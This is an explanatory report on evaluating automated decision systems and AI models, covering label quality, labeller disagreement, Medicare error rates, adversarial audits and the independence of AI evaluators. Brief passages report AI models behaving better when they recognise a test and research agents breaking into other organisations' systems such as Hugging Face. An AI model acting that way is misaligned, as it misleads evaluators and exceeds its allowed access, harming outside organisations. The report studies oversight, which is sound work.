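|---|---|---|---|
| Archive's labels | Archive's labels | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Archive's labels | Hand-reviewed labels | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Curated medical labels | Curated medical labels | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The first column of scores is the stronger evidence. The 0.64 and the 0.37 come from different kinds of model, but scores for versions of one simple method based on word frequencies fell from 0.61 to 0.37. Scores for detailed subjects fell more sharply, but the test changed along with the labels. The models only had to recover the right subjects within a list of 100 candidates when tested against the archive's labels, and the other test dropped that limit. Vasquez acknowledges the change but argues that the labels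 explain most of the fall. The models still ranked the subjects fairly well (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so part of the problem may have been deciding where to cut off the list.

The third row covers medical papers with labels from a well-maintained index. Models scored high on these papers, which Vasquez takes as a sign that the models were capable and that the mismatch in labels caused the poor results. However, these models were trained and tested on labels from the same source, so consistent labelling would produce high scores whether or not the labels were correct.

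Vasquez reviewed the 1,000 records alone, so the experiment did not measure how often a second reviewer would have agreed with him. The fall from 0.61 to 0.37 shows that his labels differ from the archive's, but it is weaker evidence about whose labels describe the reports better.

His framework also predicts the opposite error, though he did not test it. A model that learned from good labels would score badly against poor ones. If an agency got 10% of its fraud cases wrong, a perfect classifier would appear to be 90% accurate against the agency's labels, and a worse classifier that copied its mistakes could score higher.

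### When labellers disagree

Agreement between labellers is easy to overstate when most cases fall in one category. If two people each call 5% of claims fraudulent, purely at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Evaluators therefore often report *kappa*, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agreed on 92% of claims, kappa would be only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

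You can't tell from a low kappa whether the labellers made mistakes or understood the question differently. The statistical framework by Chew and colleagues, which separates hard cases from labellers' habits and momentary slips, also offers a way to investigate this. They applied it to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had decided whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

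Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of getting a label that disagreed with the consensus, although some of that link is built in because the ambiguity measure came partly from the labelling patterns. When people later reviewed their own answers, they were less likely to reject their labels for ambiguous pairs than for other pairs, because they had read the sentence in one of its reasonable senses and still stood by that reading.

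Acceptance depended more on the reviewer than on the original labeller. On average, a reviewer accepted about 90% of the labels for a typical pair. The estimated spread implies that a fairly strict reviewer would accept about 76% and a fairly lenient one about 97%. These figures are rough because they come from only four people, but they suggest that the acceptance rate in an audit with a single reviewer could differ by 20 percentage points depending on whom the auditor hired.

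If labellers disagree mainly because some cases are hard, clearer instructions and a majority vote make sense. If they disagree because each labeller consistently reads the cases differently, Chew and colleagues recommend keeping the spread of answers, because a vote would only record which reading was more common in the group. They found both patterns, but the second was stronger. They also warn that two people may agree consistently because they trained on the same examples, so the statistics alone can't show that both readings are legitimate.

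An evaluator of content moderation could publish how much its labellers disagree. Suppose five people label 1,000 removed posts. All five agree that 700 broke the rule and 60 did not, and they split on the other 240. The platform would find the 60 removals hardest to defend. Its precision is between 70% and 94%, depending on how one reads the rule.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Reviewers cannot label some outcomes, however thoroughly they investigate. For example, a university wants to admit applicants who will do well, but doing well has no single measure. Evaluators can test an admissions model against several proxies, such as first-year grades, final grades and passing a professional exam. They can also vary their assumptions about the missing outcomes, as the COMPAS reanalysis did for unseen offences.

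*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* adds a test for whether a model predicts something that it shouldn't. The evaluator names the acceptable proxies and one unacceptable outcome, such as the applicant's race, and then:

- converts the model's score into a separate probability for each outcome, using data held back for the purpose;
- calculates how far each probability was from the truth for each person, a quantity called the loss;
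- ranks the outcomes for each person, with 1 for the best predicted;
- averages the rank of the unacceptable outcome over everybody.

If the model predicted all the outcomes equally well, the unacceptable outcome's average rank would be (M + 2)/2, where M is the number of acceptable proxies. For three proxies, that is 2.5. The evaluator shuffles the ranks many times to see how often chance alone would produce an average as high as the real one. If this rarely happens, the evaluator concludes that the model predicts the unacceptable outcome worse than the proxies, and the model passes.

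The paper applies the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A version the researcher trained to conceal race did not pass either.

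The result for race needs careful interpretation because 93% of the people in the data were white. A model with no information about individual students could give each of them a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of having above-median grades. On the paper's logarithmic scale, its loss for a white student would be 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades, so race would have the lower loss for 93% of students. Converting the scores into probabilities does not remove this effect. In the version trained to conceal race, the score's correlation with race fell from 0.39 to 0.10, lower than its correlation with any of the three acceptable proxies, but that version still failed.

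The original model's AUC is better evidence against it, because AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the model's was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for above-median first-year grades.

The COMPAS recidivism score also failed the test, for race and for being under 25. The race result missed narrowly, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. The paper treats any failure as inconclusive, since the sample may be too small or the test may miss a real difference. Even a pass would not have shown that rearrest is a good proxy for crime.

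### Medicare's error rate

The United States measures payment errors in its public health programmes by reviewing cases every year. For traditional Medicare, which covers mainly people over 65, reviewers take a random sample of claims and check them against the medical records and the programme's rules. For Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, they review about 17 states a year and combine three years into a national figure. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, gives these results in CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026):

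| Programme | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Amount, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | 7.66% | 6.55% | $28.83 billion |
| Medicare Advantage (private plans) | 5.61% | 6.09% | $23.67 billion |
| Medicare drug coverage | 3.70% | 4.00% | $4.23 billion |
| Medicaid | 5.09% | 6.12% | $37.39 billion |

The three Medicare programmes together account for $56.7 billion. MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, repeats this total and warns that not all of it is fraud or abuse. The percentages are shares of money and include underpayments.

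The figures also include payments that reviewers could not judge because documents were missing, which was the most common situation across the programmes. CMS therefore counts unresolved cases as errors, whereas SoundThinking counts them as correct. Missing or inadequate documents account for 77% of Medicaid's improper payments. If all of those payments had been proper, the rate would have been about 1.4% instead of 6.12%. Because CMS publishes the 77% figure, readers can work out both ends of this range.

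Neither rate measures fraud. A clinic's lost paperwork counts as an error, while forged records could pass if they are complete. Changing what counts as an error can also change the rate, even if people fill in forms as carefully as before. CMS attributes the increase in Medicaid's rate to the end of pandemic rules that had let states skip some checks on patients and providers.

Random selection solves the problem of selective labels here, because reviewers also examine payments that nobody had suspected. The labels still aren't independent, because CMS runs the programme and must stay within a 10% limit to comply with the law. The inspector general, HHS OIG, provides an outside check by auditing whether the health department has followed the reporting law for each programme at high risk of errors, but compliance doesn't show that a second reviewer would have labelled the same claims in the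 same way.

### Cost, privacy and secrecy

The most common objection to random checks is that they take too much work, and for recall this is a serious objection. If each investigation took three hours, the 6,300 unflagged claims in the earlier example would occupy more than ten people for a year. But exposing a badly inflated precision figure takes much less work. Relabelling 50 of the agency's flags would give an estimate of 30%, plus or minus 13 points, enough to rule out the 72% in its records.

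Privacy rules can prevent outsiders from seeing the files, as they did in Amsterdam. Asking each person for permission protects them but can bias the sample, because those who refuse may differ from those who agree. If 600 of 1,000 people agree and 180 of those turn out to have been wrongly flagged, the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how many of the other 400 were wrongly flagged. Letting outside labellers work inside the agency under a duty of confidentiality avoids this problem, but they need to be able to publish their counts without the agency's approval.

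Military secrecy is harder to accommodate. Security-cleared reviewers from outside the unit that built a targeting system could examine the original intelligence for a random sample of its selections, without seeing the scores. They would be much better placed than the unit's own staff to notice when the same phone record was used both to select someone and to confirm the selection. But they might still share the army's view of who counts as a militant. The army could publish its definition so that outsiders could judge it, and the definition need not identify any person or source.

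## Adversarial audits and the independence of auditors

Outsiders need the case files to label cases independently, and the operator usually decides who sees those files. An adversarial audit can start with less access. Outsiders look for failures in a system and publish what they find whether or not the operator agrees, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Without trusted labels, they can prove some faults but can't measure overall accuracy. They may also need the operator's cooperation, which can compromise their independence.

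### Faults that need no labels

Suppose auditors take 500 benefit claims, copy each one, change only the claimant's sex in the copy, and run all 1,000 through a fraud classifier. In 60 pairs, the classifier flags only one version. If a claimant's sex has no bearing on whether a claim is fraudulent, both versions should get the same answer, so the auditors have found one error in each of these 60 pairs without knowing which claims were fraudulent.

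In each of the other 440 pairs, the classifier could be right about both versions or wrong about both, so its error rate on the 1,000 inputs could be anywhere from 6% to 94%. In general, if *d* of *n* pairs get different answers, the error rate is between d/2n and 1 − d/2n.

A matched-input test can also miss discrimination that works through other inputs. Amsterdam's model had no input for gender, so auditors could not have varied gender in such a test, yet in the pilot the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. Comparing how often a system flags each group can reveal such a gap. Unequal rates don't prove that the system is wrong, since one group may break the rules more often, but outside data can help show how many flags are wrong. If a classifier flags 30% of a group and a reliable survey finds that at most 12% of the group have made an error, then at least 18 of every 30 flags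 are wrong.

Auditors can also construct cases whose answers they know. An auditor who sets off a firework near a gunshot sensor knows the sound wasn't a gunshot, and one who invents a benefit claimant knows the claimant's earnings. The operator can still object that the case is unrealistic.

The failures auditors find this way are a poor guide to how often a system fails. As with Anthropic's sandbox test, the real failure rate depends on how often similar situations arise in ordinary use. More skilled testers might also have found more failures in the same system. To estimate accuracy, somebody still has to label a random sample of real cases.

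### Access to three welfare models

Lighthouse Reports had a different kind of access in each of its investigations of welfare models. Rotterdam gave the reporters its model file and accidentally disclosed the training data. Amsterdam ran the reporters' tests itself, and the Swedish data came from the inspectorate.

| | What the reporters had | What it allowed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
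| Rotterdam | The model and its training data | Changing facts about a person and scoring them again | Outcomes for people the city never investigated |
| Amsterdam | Results of tests the city ran for them | Comparing wrong flags across groups | Individual records, and a way to check the city's work |
| Sweden | Outcomes for selected and randomly chosen parents | Estimating false positive rates | The model, its inputs and combined characteristics |

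The Swedish data gave the best evidence about error rates, although the reporters never saw the model. Access to the model was more useful for finding out why a score was high. The Rotterdam reporters could do this after the city disclosed its data by accident, but auditors can't count on that happening.

Amsterdam's arrangement is easier to repeat because it protects people's privacy, but outsiders have to trust the operator to run their tests correctly. They could check this by including an invented data set whose correct result they already know. The Swedish route depended on a public body outside the agency's control that had its own copy of the data.

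### Why querying a model is not enough

Outsiders can test a commercial AI model by sending it questions through an ordinary account. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that evaluators also need controlled access to a model's internals and to information about where its training data came from, so that they can find vulnerabilities its answers don't reveal.

A model may behave better because it recognises a test, which strengthens this argument. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, calls for deeper access for that reason.

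Testing a finished model may also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?*, in the journal Science, makes a similar point. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what happened.

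Giving evaluators deeper access creates risks. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, lists the exposure of trade secrets, weaker safeguards against misuse, and harm to the privacy of people whose data evaluators see. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees the questions could train a model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test designed to prevent this, in which, Google DeepMind researchers write, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

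### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who tests a system without permission may break the company's terms of service. The NTIA report says that researchers risk legal claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement or getting around technical controls. AI companies can also close researchers' accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, based on a review of seven companies' policies, says that many companies block some requests in ways that stop researchers from finding safety problems.

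The usual proposal is a *safe harbour*, a promise or law that protects researchers who test a system in good faith. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for such legal protections. A company could reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, so a safe harbour can require testers to follow set practices, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it.

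These protections matter most for adversarial audits because the company has not agreed to the test. An auditor who works under contract has permission, but the company can influence the terms and decide whether to renew.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this influence matters comes from outside AI. In Gujarat, a state in western India, certain polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

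They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group went on hiring auditors as before. For the other group, they made these changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers went back to a random selection of factories and repeated the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

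The researchers also had engineers measure emissions at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the true share was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. If all the reported violations were real, the auditors had recorded about 88% of violating factories as compliant.

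Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked in both groups at once also reported more truthfully under the new rules, which suggests that the difference came from their incentives rather than their skill or character. Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Because the experiment changed several things together, it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

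### What would carry over to AI

AI companies choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors and as social media platforms still do under the Digital Services Act. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests following the example of the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that grew out of steam boiler safety.

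A central pool would probably be the easiest of Gujarat's reforms to copy. Random assignment would be harder, since only a few organisations can test the most advanced models. For back-checks, a second team could repeat part of an evaluation without knowing the first team's results.

Even an unpaid auditor may not be fully independent, because it may want the company to invite it back. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR disclosed this arrangement, and also that Anthropic could review and edit its draft summary before METR approved the final version. It also disclosed that most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

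Gujarat's auditors also had an advantage that better incentives can't provide, because they were measuring a physical quantity against a legal limit and an engineer could repeat the measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that outsiders could check. Two honest evaluators could therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether its risk is "low". Paying them from a central pool would make it easier for them to report their disagreement, but it would not determine which of them was right.

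### The January 2026 auditing proposal

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a plan for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors would use confidential information to check the companies' safety and security claims, and would judge the companies against regulations, industry practice and their own policies. The plan covers deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

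It has four "AI Assurance Levels":

- Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI generally.
- Level 2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

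By this scale, even the best current audits can't exclude the possibility that a company has misled its auditors.

The plan would let auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking those the company selected, so the company would no longer have the power to define success. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A finding would lapse once its assumptions stopped being true.

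To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It could use back-checks like Gujarat's and ask auditors to explain results that regularly looked better than a second team's.

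### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a shorter-term standard for judging whether a particular evaluation was independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, published it in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main conditions, and a critical essay by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes its rules on conflicts of interest.

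- Access: evaluators must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally they can examine its internals. A company can prepare for a fixed list of questions more easily.
- Resources: evaluators need enough computing and time to repeat tests and follow up on surprises.
- Autonomy: evaluators decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- Transparency: evaluators explain their methods so that readers can judge them.
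- Control (section 2.2): the company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Conflicts of interest (section 2.4): the evaluator must clearly disclose them. Item 3 covers ownership stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator. Item 5 asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

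Most of these conditions describe how much freedom the evaluator had. The standard handles conflicts of interest largely through disclosure, which leaves readers to decide how much a conflict matters. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary of Mythos 5.1, which is in tension with the autonomy condition even though METR had the final say.

### Criticism of the evaluators

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's members are too close to the industry to call themselves independent. He writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money is linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble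 for trusted AI cops*, reports that others have attacked evaluators for the same connection.

He asks readers to imagine an oil company's investors funding the organisation that inspects it. He also quotes METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which uses the test of whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning of the staff's conflicts. These connections are a reason for suspicion, but they do not show that any evaluation was biased. Funders who worry about AI risk might also prefer evaluators who exaggerate the danger, which would be a different bias from the one in Gujarat.

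Some people involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He criticised the standard in a second essay, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on December 3. His objections include these:

- Jobs: AEF-1 asks about current employment but not about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.
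- Competitors: the rule against control applies to the company under evaluation, not to its rivals. OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If it still holds a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.
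- Future access: an evaluator who expects to need the company's permission again has a reason to be lenient now.
- Donors: the people who fund an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The checklist's gap about jobs had already come up in practice. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was "No". METR reported the job talks on its own disclosures page, which is Bak-Coleman's source, although the checklist did not require it to. A question about employment in the past few years and any current job talks would close this gap.

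Future access is a harder problem because no disclosure rule can change who controls the model. Bak-Coleman argues that the structure would undermine public trust even if donors have given their shares to charity and former employees have sold theirs, as he expects defenders to reply. A blind back-check by people without these ties could test whether the structure also affects the results.

### Evaluators inside companies

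In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving this access in October. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and with Accenture, the consulting firm that had helped build Rotterdam's fraud model. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

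AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies and should keep full editorial control. It also says that companies should let in several evaluators and allow them to publish their disagreements, which would work like having two people label each case.

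GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. It also recommends agreeing on access rights in advance, so that a company can't restrict them after evaluators find something worrying. It accepts the need for security measures such as company-managed devices and activity logs, but warns that too much company control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence.

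METR's November work is an early test of the idea. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So an embedded evaluator was able to disagree publicly about a label the company had assigned itself.

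The public still could not check who was right, a difficulty that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states in its title. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said that the redacted evidence could help other AI developers, and METR added that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

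Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and no powers that Anthropic can't take away. METR did disagree with Anthropic over the threshold, which is some evidence that it won't simply repeat what the company says, although it accepted the company's main conclusion. The point about powers still stands, because Anthropic can dismiss METR in a way that a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

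OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building embedded evaluations around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. This would partly answer Cotra's objection that there is nothing standard to audit, provided companies write down their claims before the evaluators begin. Apollo also warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions.

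### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center study found no specific public response to 154 of 179 significant risks. It drew on 449 evaluation reports published by governments, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about leading models, of which 211 were adverse findings that might indicate a safety hazard by the companies' own published standards.

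The study counted a response only if the company had publicly described a specific action, such as adding a safeguard, and linked it to the finding. It therefore measures public accountability better than it measures repairs. Governments did little more with the findings. The study documented policy responses to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one involved binding action.

These figures depend on the researchers' labels too, because the researchers decided which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate. One of them, Stephen Casper, co-wrote both the GovAI paper and the January auditing proposal. But the responses they looked for are public, so others can repeat the count, and companies that disagree could point to the fixes they made.

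In Gujarat, the audit reports went to a regulator that could penalise factories, so the factories had a reason to cut pollution. Most outside findings about AI do not go to anyone with comparable power.

### Who has the means to evaluate

An evaluator needs more than access. Adan and colleagues distinguish *design authority*, the power to decide what to test and what counts as harm, from *infrastructure authority*, control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the tests require. Their framework also covers the terms of access, whether the resources are good enough for the purpose, and whether the evaluator can publish and continue its work without anyone else's approval.

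In twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, African researchers often supplied data, language skills and test questions, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing and the evaluation framework. Projects whose researchers designed the tests but didn't control the resources never achieved more than partial independence.

Ten government AI institutes divided the work in a similar way in three joint exercises. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis, and there is no record that Kenya ran any models. Kenya's contribution was substantial, but the published record does not show that it could have repeated the evaluation alone.

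Twelve projects are a small sample, and the researchers worked from published documents, which may leave out informal arrangements. They also treat a charitable grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the grant period. Bak-Coleman would object to that. METR has far more resources than the African projects, but it has a similar weakness. It can design its own tests of an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic decides whether it can run them.

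### What the law requires as of December 2026

Under the European Union's AI Act, suppliers assess their own compliance for most high-risk systems, including those that help decide who receives public benefits and those that predict reoffending. Outside bodies are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems, such as facial recognition. A welfare agency that builds its own model will therefore usually judge for itself whether the model complies.

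For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act requires companies to carry out evaluations, including adversarial tests, and gives the European Commission power to evaluate models itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, commented in April on draft rules that would clarify this power. The Act mentions access through a query interface and other technical means, including source code. The draft adds model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and all the access the company's own employees have. The Commission has also published a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

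California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California was among the governments that wanted to make audits mandatory. AVERI, the auditing institute Brundage leads, endorsed SB 315, which Illinois has since enacted. MINT Research says that giving auditors access to confidential information is becoming a legal obligation.

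Federal arrangements are mostly voluntary. The White House completed a testing framework in August 2026 but had not published the document or the measures it would use, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Outsiders therefore could not judge how the framework defined a pass. Companies that signed the later White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

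The industry's position is more cautious than some of its leaders' promises. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than the public.

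In November Amodei went beyond his September commitment and called for legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading companies. Under such a law, a company could no longer end outside scrutiny whenever it liked, but it could still strongly influence the results if it could choose and pay its evaluators.
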